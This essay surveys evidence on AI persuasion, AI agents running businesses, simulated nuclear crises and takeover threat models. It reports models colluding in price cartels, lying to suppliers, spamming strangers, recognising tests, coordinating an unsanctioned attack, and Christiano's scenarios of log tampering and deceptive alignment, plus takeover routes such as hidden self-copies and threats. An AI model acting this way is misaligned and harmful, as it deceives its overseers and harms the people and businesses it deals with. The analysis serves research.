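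None of these results shows that AI can make people act against interests they understand. Signing a petition you agree with or giving a few pence to a children's charity isn't against your interest. The readers were poor at identifying what the AI was promoting. Only about 18% of the products they named were really sponsored, counting readers who noticed nothing as zero. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. When offered a dollar for their book, readers whom the AI had steered kept it about as often as everyone else. After learning of the steering, only about 5% more of them switched to the dollar.

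Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The quiz comes closest to testing this, because people lost money by following bad advice, and its results are mild evidence against the prediction. But the human persuaders were not experts, and the quiz takers were misled about a fact rather than persuaded to knowingly give up something they wanted. The quiz therefore didn't test whether AI could get an engineer to hand over a password that she knows she must protect.

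A simple model shows why success at the first kind of task is weak evidence of success at the second. Suppose people's willingness to do something follows a bell curve, and a conversation raises everyone's willingness by 0.4 standard deviations. If half of them would have done it anyway, the share rises from 50% to 66%. If the act is so demanding that only people three standard deviations above the average would do it, the share rises from 0.13% to 0.47%. The same skill persuades 16 people in 100 in the first case and about 3 in 1,000 in the second. At the second rate, an AI that needs one particular engineer will almost certainly fail, but one that can approach a million people and needs any few hundred of them will succeed, as mass fraud already does.

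### Scarce attention and fading effects

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested an assistant that had to find its own chances to persuade. They built a chatbot with the usual features and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

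The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, these effects would have amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion had less effect partly because the chatbot had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations among people who saw at least one mention. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but their opinions moved no further.

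Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would be easier to catch, and outside testers could check whether a chatbot's answers had changed.

Persuasive effects also fade. Hackenburg and Tappin's team found that about 40% of the opinion change from a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months after the contest with debaters, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

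None of these experiments had a second persuader argue the other side to the same person, and such rival messages may weaken AI persuasion further. The political communication researcher Felix Simon concludes in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to affect election results much in the near future, though he worries that it could erode trust in institutions.

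One reply is that small effects add up. If ten million voters used the same chatbot, a one-point shift would amount to 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. The one-point estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The experiment used deliberately mild instructions, and a determined company could train a model to persuade in addition to instructing it to.

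Another reply is that people may come to trust an AI they talk to every day. The evidence so far doesn't support this much. Velez and colleagues found that the effect did not clearly grow from week to week, and the somewhat larger effect among people who trusted the chatbot could have been chance. The quiz takers followed Claude less as they got to know it. But twelve weeks with a trip-planning assistant is a poor guide to years of confiding in an AI companion, and an AI that was honest until it mattered would give people no early reason to distrust it.

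### Influence over a few powerful people

An AI might not need to persuade the public. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a modest advantage in persuasion is enough if the targets are people such as the heads of AI companies. They already expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone else, are biased in favour of what they helped to create. Limited attention is also less of an obstacle, because they may talk to their own company's models for hours.

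A small advantage can also grow when a group decides by vote. Suppose an AI raises its chance of winning over each member of a five-person board from 50% to 60%. If the members decide independently, its chance of winning a majority rises from 50% to 68%. But board members usually talk to one another, so a single member might turn the others against the AI's position or persuade them to accept it.

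The experiments are weak evidence about targets like these. They measured average effects on strangers who had at most a little money at stake, while a chief executive has far more to lose and has advisers, lawyers and long practice at being lobbied. An AI also can't learn to persuade one particular person by trial and error on thousands of others unless that person is fairly typical. A reader commenting on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* guessed, contrary to Altman, that superhuman mathematics and programming would arrive long before superhuman persuasion, partly because feedback on persuasion takes so long. That seems wrong for short conversations about policy, where AI is already ahead, but it may well be right for winning over a wary and powerful person across several months.

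### Persuasion without a plan

Persuasion alone is most useful when one conversation leads to an act that is hard to reverse even if the person regrets it the next day, such as revealing a password or making a payment. An AI that was superhuman only at persuasion could therefore be very good at fraud, getting secrets out of employees, or talking its way past someone supposed to supervise it.

It would do much worse at anything that depends on people staying persuaded. If 85% of an opinion change disappears within a year, the members of a coalition have to be persuaded again and again unless they also have something to gain from it. Somebody must work out what each member wants, decide whom to approach first, and make sure the promises are compatible. An agent that promises a union higher wages and the employer lower costs may convince both at first, then lose their support when they next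 meet. In the game Diplomacy, the AI system Cicero needed a separate planner to choose the moves that its messages were meant to support.

A persuasive agent that couldn't plan could ask people to plan for it, but it would then depend on strategists whose advice it couldn't judge and who could use its skill for their own purposes. Kokotajlo's essay described a similar arrangement, in which human movements supply the goals and plans and AI supplies the converts. Kokotajlo later called the essay's subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", a mistake. Superhuman persuasion could shift a great deal of power early, but if the AI couldn't plan, that power would probably go to the people who controlled it.

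## How well do general AI agents handle businesses and crises?

Running a business or managing a crisis requires planning, persuasion and adaptation together, so trials of these tasks come closer to real strategy than tests of any single skill. By December 2026, general AI agents could run a small shop at a profit when its customers were already in the building, but they lost money in three public trials where they had to find customers themselves. They could also bluff and make threats in a simulated nuclear crisis, but nobody has shown that they handle one better than human experts would.

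### A shop with ready customers

In early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran this experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, emailed suppliers and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work.

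The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Employees also talked it into many discounts. One pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

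Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Anthropic did not train these models to run shops, but it gave Claudius better tools, including customer records, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business opened branches in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

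Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. This example shows how little a second copy of a model may add when its task is to catch the first one's mistakes.

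Claudius was still easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such deals. It also accepted one person's unsupported account of a staff vote and announced that an employee had become the company's real chief executive. A similar pair of agents did much worse in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, which was a better test of strategy because the customers were reporters trying to exploit them. According to Futurism, the agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

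### Bargaining on people's behalf

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how AI agents negotiate. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about belongings they might sell and things they might buy. Each employee got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees, who later exchanged the goods. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

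Anthropic secretly ran other versions of the market in which a random half of the participants had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large, since the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it for $38. Better general models therefore seem to bargain better, at least against other models.

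The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no measurable effect after Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. Similar instructions raised win rates considerably in O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game, so their effect seems to depend on the setting. No humans negotiated in Project Deal, so we can't tell from it whether Opus would out-bargain a good human dealer.

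### A simulated year in business

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested models repeatedly on the same simulated business, a vending machine for which they ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee. Each task was easy, but a run involved more than 20 million tokens of text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese account of Andon Labs' work, Claude once tried to contact the FBI because it had decided that someone had hacked its bank account.

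Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of *Vending-Bench*. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

| Model | Scores reported | Average final balance |
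|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Early 2026 | $3,591 |
| Gemini 3 | Early 2026 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | $8,017 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | $5,422 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |

The early scores come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* and the later ones from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by about $822 a month.

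It is uncertain how these results compare with human performance. technews reports that Claude Opus 4 passed the human baseline on the original test in May 2025. No human manager has a published score on the second version, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra made. If the straight-line trend continued, AI would reach that figure in mid-2031.

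Models also rank differently on Vending-Bench 2 than they do in general ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models lead Epoch AI's general capability index. Yet Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, trailed GPT-6 Astra both on Vending-Bench 2 and in the betting games of Shadarevian and colleagues. This mildly supports, as further evidence, the idea that strategic skill is partly separate from general capability.

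Fable 5.2 may also have scored as it did because it recognised that it was being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that the model recognised the test and recalled the paper behind it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it haggled weakly. A model may run a business differently if it thinks everyone it deals with is fake, so the score may be a poor guide to Fable 5.2's business ability.

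Andon Labs also runs an arena in which several models operate vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in one contest GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Models also lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than the true prices. In another run, a supplier matched a quote that Opus 5.5 had invented.

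GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, and Andon Labs never saw it lie, so lying was not necessary for success. These tactics also don't show how the models would do against human competitors, who could sue over a broken contract or report a cartel.

### Businesses that have to find customers

A vending machine or an office shop has potential customers nearby, but most new businesses have to find theirs. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave an agent a working phone app, a computer, $350 and 24 hours. The agent made several useful improvements to the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, and the agent earned no new revenue.

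Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) repeated the experiment, giving each of seven models $300 and 72 hours. The models sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites, but no customers. Qwen 3.8 offered to review people's software for a fee. When email providers blocked its messages, it sent strangers invoices for work they hadn't ordered, because the payment company would deliver those. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of job seekers from a public forum and sent them so many offers that one complained publicly. Most of the agents were idle for more than half the time, and one paused for over 40 hours.

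Andon Labs ran a better-controlled trial at the end of November, with newer models and a ban on unsolicited messages. Three models each started five businesses, and each business had $1,000, a bank account, a card and a website (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The models ran the businesses without human help, and all 15 lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
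|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to pay. Fable 5.2 sold permit reports to builders and funeral programmes, but spent more on advertising than it earned. It was well behind an ordinary business at turning visitors into customers, but not hopelessly so. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At the human rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $940 more, nearly enough to cancel the combined loss of $1,013 if filling the extra orders had cost nothing.

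In April 2026, Andon Labs put one agent in charge of a shop in San Francisco and another in charge of a café in Stockholm. Both businesses were still losing money in September, according to technews, though high rents and wages would make either one hard for a person to run too. Andon Labs says the agents perform noticeably better with each new model.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Business trials rarely involve an opponent who wants the agent to fail. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, six between each pair and one by each model against a copy of itself. The seven scenarios included a dispute over resources, a test of an alliance and a threat to a regime's survival.

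On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved simultaneously. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them only as descriptions, without numbers. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that suffered it knew it was unintended.

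| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when little was at stake, which made it look reliable. Once the crisis became nuclear, it usually did something more violent than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half of the time, whatever the stakes, and it wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated an attack or threat it had chosen.

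GPT-5.2 held back and lost every game without a deadline, but it could be ruthless when there was one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack just before time ran out. Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation, but GPT-5.2 may not have held back as part of a plan. It was just as restrained in games where restraint led only to defeat, so the deadline may simply have overridden its usual behavior.

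The models often judged their opponents well but failed to act on those judgments. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2 then struck. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap between beliefs and decisions in much simpler games. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them during the tournament, even when it was losing. Skilled negotiators make concessions when doing so gets them something more valuable.

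These games show that models can bluff, track an opponent's reliability and change their behaviour when time is short. They are weak evidence of how good the models are, partly because no humans played. An average player would match or beat Claude's overall record of eight wins and four losses about 19% of the time by luck. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways from those without, so something other than the deadline may have reversed the results. Every game had a winner, including those with nuclear strikes, but a real government that "won" a nuclear war might have ruined its country.

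### Comparisons with human experts

The closest comparison with experts dates from 2024, when Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario, and they failed to take account of differences between opponents. The last two are strategic weaknesses. Greater aggression is harder to judge, because nobody knows which choices would have ended the crisis on better terms.

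Differences in aggression between models may depend more on how companies train them than on how capable they are. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 standard games from economics. The models differed little in how well they competed and coordinated. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single rounds. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did, and cooperation could change sharply from one version to the next. A government that tested one model in a crisis game would therefore learn little about how the next version would behave.

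Armed forces are also experimenting with AI in wargames. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) collects recent stories about this from the US Marine Corps University and NATO's exercises on the Arctic. But there appears to be no public trial in which a military measured whether an AI's plans worked better than a human staff's.

### Why are the same models better at software and mathematics?

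These results seem surprising because the same models can produce work in software and mathematics that would take skilled people days or longer. The agent that couldn't find a customer for its phone app was good at improving the app. The most forceful action that agents have taken together in the real world was also in computing. METR found in August 2026 that hundreds of them had coordinated in an unsanctioned attack on a company.

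One explanation is training, which relies on checking results, and results are much harder to check in business. Developers also train models to be helpful, which Anthropic suspects caused many of Claudius's mistakes. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) similarly found that its agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. If training is the problem, performance should improve quickly once developers address it, as it has in the vending simulation. Grok's score rose from $35 to $10,537 between versions 4.3 and 4.7, although general improvements in the model could also have caused this. Helpfulness can't explain every failure, however, because the agents that spammed job seekers and invoiced strangers also made no money.

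Another possibility is that the models lack some necessary ability, such as lasting memory. Claudius brought back the discounts it had just abolished, and Anthropic named learning and memory as substantial problems in the first phase. Better records then helped. But Petersson found no clear link between when a run collapsed and when the model's working memory filled up, and the best models now keep a steady pace through the whole simulated year. Poor memory also probably doesn't explain the failure to find a customer in three days.

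Part of what agents lacked in the real businesses was access. GPT-6.2 Astra asked for human help 21 times and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. However well it plans, an agent with a new email address can't sign contracts, call former colleagues or draw on a reputation built over years, as a human founder can. This lack of access still counts against the agent under Weinstein-Raun's definition, but people could provide access much faster than they could fix poor judgement.

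The third explanation is that business outcomes are too noisy to reveal skill. Noise is a serious problem for rankings in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the 77-hour trial, where the same model's losses varied widely between businesses. GPT-6.2 Astra's five losses ranged from $18 to $254 and Fable's from $95 to $503. If the two models were equally good, their average losses would still differ by at least the actual $113 about a quarter of the time. But noise can't explain selling cubes below cost or agreeing to an illegal contract, because those decisions are visibly bad whatever happens next.

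Training and access together explain most of these failures better than memory or luck does. Some of what looks like poor strategy may also be a more general difficulty with work that isn't clearly specified. Hong tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

### What a fair test would require

No trial has yet put leading agents and first-rate human teams in the same contest. The easiest place to start would be Vending-Bench 2. A person who spent two minutes on each message would need 100 to 200 hours to complete a simulated year, so testing a few dozen experienced managers would be expensive but possible. Their results would replace the $63,000 estimate. The simulation would need new suppliers and demand patterns that no model could have read about, and both sides would need a chance to practise.

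A test with real businesses would need far more of them. Suppose results vary between businesses with a standard deviation of s, and the researchers want to detect a difference of d between the average human and AI results. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each side needs about

n = 2 · (2.8 · s / d)²

businesses. In the 77-hour trial, s was about $138 for the two leading models, so detecting a difference of $100 would take about 30 businesses on each side instead of five. Running them for a year would give customers time to return and competitors time to respond, but results would also vary more.

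Both sides would need the same money, tools and legal standing, including someone authorised to sign contracts for the AI. The organisers would also have to decide how to count labour. GPT-6 Astra's simulated year cost $810 in computing fees, far less than a manager's wages for the same work, so an AI could make more profit despite lower sales. The score should also subtract any losses that fraud, spam or broken promises cause other people, or the test would reward agents for causing them.

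A crisis test would need teams of experienced diplomats and officers to play against the models. The two sides would swap countries after each game so that neither benefited from a stronger starting position. The players would have to agree beforehand on what counts as success, including how much a nuclear strike counts against the side that "wins". The same teams would also need to play repeatedly, since a human team might lose the first few games and then learn to exploit a model that never makes concessions. Payne has published the code for the simulation, so the tournament could begin with the scenarios the models have already played.

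## Would better strategy be enough to beat humans who also have AI?

Better strategy would probably not be enough. Any company, army or government that faced a strategically skilled AI could use AI too, so the AI would also need comparable resources and opponents who couldn't get equally good help. An AI could also dominate without being the better strategist.

### A human chief executive with AI advisers

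Barak and Edelman imagine a competition between two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI able to plan over years, but expect it to have no significant advantage over people who use what they call short-term AI.

Short-term AI pursues goals whose results people can soon judge, such as writing a program that passes its tests or picking shares that do well over the next week. It can still act in the world, for example by driving a car or placing trades. A long-term goal would be to maximise a company's value over the next decade.

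In the second firm, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains how it would improve a measure people understand. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the chief executive could later check whether the share had risen. An AI chief executive would have an advantage only if it found good strategies that nobody could explain briefly. Barak and Edelman compare these to a chess program's queen sacrifice that works because the program has an answer to every possible reply. The full explanation is an enormous tree of moves, and the sacrifice pays off only if the player keeps following the program's moves to the end.

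They doubt that such strategies would help much in business, because they expect diminishing returns to intelligence over long horizons. They also argue that checking an answer is easier than finding it, so a complex system could explain its reasoning to a simpler checker. For example, undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics even though it took thousands of years to discover. Edelman added in the comments that even if cleverer chief executives would do better, AI tools might fully make up the difference.

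Chess is a less comforting precedent. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person would add nothing. A person can still match the best program by playing whatever it recommends, but a chief executive who followed an AI's advice in the same way would be leaving the decisions to the AI.

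### Problems with short-term helpers

The human-led firm also needs tools that do what its chief executive wants. Vanessa Kosoy, the commenter who had defended business and military talent, imagined people with short-term AI fighting a cyberwar against a long-term AI. They would have to turn aims such as "prevent hacking" into goals that a tool could pursue. Barak replied that hacking is fairly easy to specify, because people already catalogue security flaws and can verify that an attack works. Kosoy conceded that her example was poor, but said that fully specifying how realistic software should behave would take colossal effort, and that proving a program secure doesn't help if the attacker finds a flaw in the hardware. It would be harder still to verify that a country's defences against biological attack had no gaps.

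The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection, that AI trained on short tasks might acquire long-term aims that nobody intended. Suppose a company rewards an AI programmer for how well its code performs in the first hour after release. The AI may learn to raise its score by hiding complaints or altering logs. Weeks later, the company discovers some of this and trains the AI not to do it. The AI might then learn not to tamper, or it might learn to tamper only in ways that nobody would discover later. In the second case, its aims would extend long past the first hour. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using similar methods.

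Christiano also described deceptive alignment, in which an AI performs well in training so that training won't change its goals. An AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to do this, so its good performance wouldn't reveal its goals. He estimated about a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem that resisted simple fixes and arose early enough to matter.

Edelman answered that AI tools would have to deceive people extremely consistently to defeat the argument, since otherwise people would still have some tools they could trust. Christiano agreed that inconsistent deception would be much less dangerous, but thought people might be unable to tell which tools to trust. Edelman also doubted that separate AIs would cover for one another. The unsanctioned attack that METR investigated in 2026 shows that hundreds of agents can coordinate, though it doesn't show that they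 have lasting aims of their own.

People may also give up decisions because supervision is slow. If an AI adviser makes 200 recommendations a day and a manager needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all takes about 33 hours. The manager could check one in ten and approve the rest unread, but then the AI would be making most of the decisions. Competition adds to the pressure to hand over decisions. One reader of the essay suggested that almost everyone would adopt long-term AI even if it were only mildly more powerful, as if it had 50% more computing power.

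Barak thinks people would trust an AI to lead a company or country only if it were far better than humans. Kosoy replied that an AI could use a human as a front, and that plenty of people would volunteer for the wealth and status. Andon Labs has already put AI agents in charge of a shop and a café, so some owners need little persuading when the stakes are small.

### A threshold that moves

A commenter on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* pointed out that if AI tools make human groups better at strategy, a threshold based on the best groups keeps rising, and AI might become arbitrarily powerful without ever crossing it. If the threshold ignores the tools, an AI could cross it and still be weaker than the people it faced, and it would be strange to say that humanity had lost.

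Weinstein-Raun accepted that the threshold would move, as it did when crowdfunding gave people a new way to coordinate. The reader then asked whether the most obvious way to stay safe was to keep human groups ahead of AI. Weinstein-Raun thought this was possible in principle but not a central hope, because AI agents could use many of the same improvements. The exceptions are changes to people themselves, such as brain-computer interfaces or "superbabies" (children whose genes were selected or edited for high ability).

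Whether the threshold keeps moving depends on how much people still add to their tools. Suppose a team can use an AI as good as its opponent for the tasks AI does better, and its own people for everything else. The team also loses some performance by combining the two, because people need time to read, discuss and check. The scores below are invented.

| Skill | Humans alone | AI agent | Humans with AI | Improved AI agent |
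|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Planning | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Negotiation | 8 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Cost of working together | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |

The first agent beats unaided people but loses to people who use AI. The improved agent beats both, even though people are still better at negotiation. Its improvement doesn't help the assisted team because that team already had better negotiators. The level of ability AI needs to beat assisted people can therefore stop rising before AI surpasses people at everything, which may be roughly what happened in chess.

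The example assumes that people can get an AI as good as the one they face. If a laboratory kept its best model to itself, that model could overtake assisted humans much sooner.

### Copying the winning strategy

Weinstein-Raun's answer relies on "strategy-stealing", a term from game theory. In the board game Hex, two players take turns claiming cells, and an extra cell never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could claim any cell and then copy that strategy.

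Christiano applied the idea to AI in a 2019 post, *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He imagined that unaligned AI, which pursues goals people don't share, controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Following an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor, he divided the people into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, each should expect to end up with 1% of the influence over the future, so people would keep 99% in total.

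The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use, a group of people with similar resources has one that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can use later for whatever they decide they want. Flexibility matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI might have a fixed goal from the start.

Christiano asked whether people could copy AI, and Weinstein-Raun argued that AI can also copy people. If both kinds of copying work, cleverness gives neither side a lasting advantage, and the side that starts with more resources will tend to stay ahead. Humans would start with more because they own nearly everything.

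Christiano thinks the assumption can fail in several ways, most importantly if people can't align their own AI. They would then be unable to copy the unaligned AI's thinking, however much they owned. If the human side held 99% of all resources, but AIs that secretly shared the unaligned AI's aims managed half of that share, people would really control 49.5% of the total and the unaligned AIs 50.5%.

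The assumption can also fail because people are physically fragile. Players in Hex can hurt each other only by winning, but an AI could threaten to kill people, perhaps with an engineered virus, and they might have no equally frightening threat to make in return.

People also want to live well now, so they spend some of the income that an AI could reinvest. If both sides earn 10% a year on what they own, but people spend half of that income and the AI reinvests all of it, an AI that starts with 1% of everything will own half after about 99 years. People would have plenty of time to notice and respond. They would have much less time if the ratio of the AI's resources to theirs doubled every year, because the AI would then own as much as they do in under seven years.

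Finally, people can't copy a strategy until they know about it. Rivals soon competed for the profits of the AI that traded on Kalshi, because anyone could see that money was being made there. But a country's rivals might not discover a secret military plan until it had succeeded.

### Equal skill and unequal resources

If opponents can copy strategy, resources matter more. Ozzie Gooen gave the example of an agent on a laptop, and someone replied that an agent without means is not strategically superhuman. Gooen was still doubtful, because even the most strategically capable human groups are not very powerful without a lot of resources. Gooen accepted that an AI with better strategy than humans and $10 billion "could do a fair bit of damage", but expected such agents to have only a limited advantage at first, since people would be using many other AI capabilities.

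*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (Gooen, 2025) argues that people underrate AI's potential to automate high-level strategic thinking. Someone can agree and still doubt that better strategy would be enough to beat humans who also have AI, because an AI's strategic judgement can be very valuable without enabling it to defeat everyone who opposes it.

A simple model that economists use for contests shows how skill and resources combine. If s is skill and r is resources, the first side's chance of winning is

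P = s₁r₁ / (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂)

| AI's skill compared with its opponent's | Equal resources | One tenth of the resources | One thousandth of the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Twice as great | 67% | 17% | 0.2% |
| Ten times as great | 91% | 50% | 1% |

Under the formula, an agent with a tenth of its opponent's resources would need to be ten times as skilled to have an even chance. Real contests don't follow the formula exactly. In some, extra resources soon stop helping, and in hacking, a single unknown flaw may matter more than a large budget. But the formula shows why an agent can be better at strategy than any general staff and still lose to an ordinary army with far more resources.

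A skilled agent might also acquire the resources it lacks. To turn $1,000 into $10 billion, it would have to double its money about 23 times. The Kalshi trading AI doubled its money nearly 16 times in seven months, but its founder didn't expect it to repeat that. It would be much faster for the agent to persuade someone to give it control of $10 billion, and an owner who wanted better returns might agree without being manipulated.

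### Dominance without better strategy

An AI with no edge in strategy could still dominate through a technological lead. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at engineering and hacking. One reader of their essay argued that an AI with no advantage at complicated long-term plans would make short ones. It could hack into as many computers as possible, run hidden copies of itself there, and use its engineering skill to build machines so that it no longer needed people. This plan would fail if the defenders' AI were nearly as good.

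A technological lead doesn't stop a poor strategist from acting too early. Seth Herd, commenting on Lee's post about a first AGI that is good at engineering but bad at strategy, said a botched takeover attempt might alert people in time to prevent a second one. He thought this moderately unlikely.

An AI system could also make up for lacking better strategy by making more choices than humans. Weinstein-Raun has speculated about measuring "steering power" in bits per second. By one estimate, a person can take in or put out only about 10 to 50 bits of information per second, so ten billion people would have at most 500 gigabits per second between them, even if all their actions were independent. An AI system that made meaningful choices at a higher rate might shape more of the future even if none of those choices were unusually good. Weinstein-Raun admits that the idea has problems, including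 how to count the machines that people use to extend their influence.

Christiano worried about a world in which AIs do almost all the work. If many of them had compatible aims that people didn't share, those meant to defend humanity might join the others. None of them would need to plan better than a person, because people would have nobody else to run their power stations or inspect their software.

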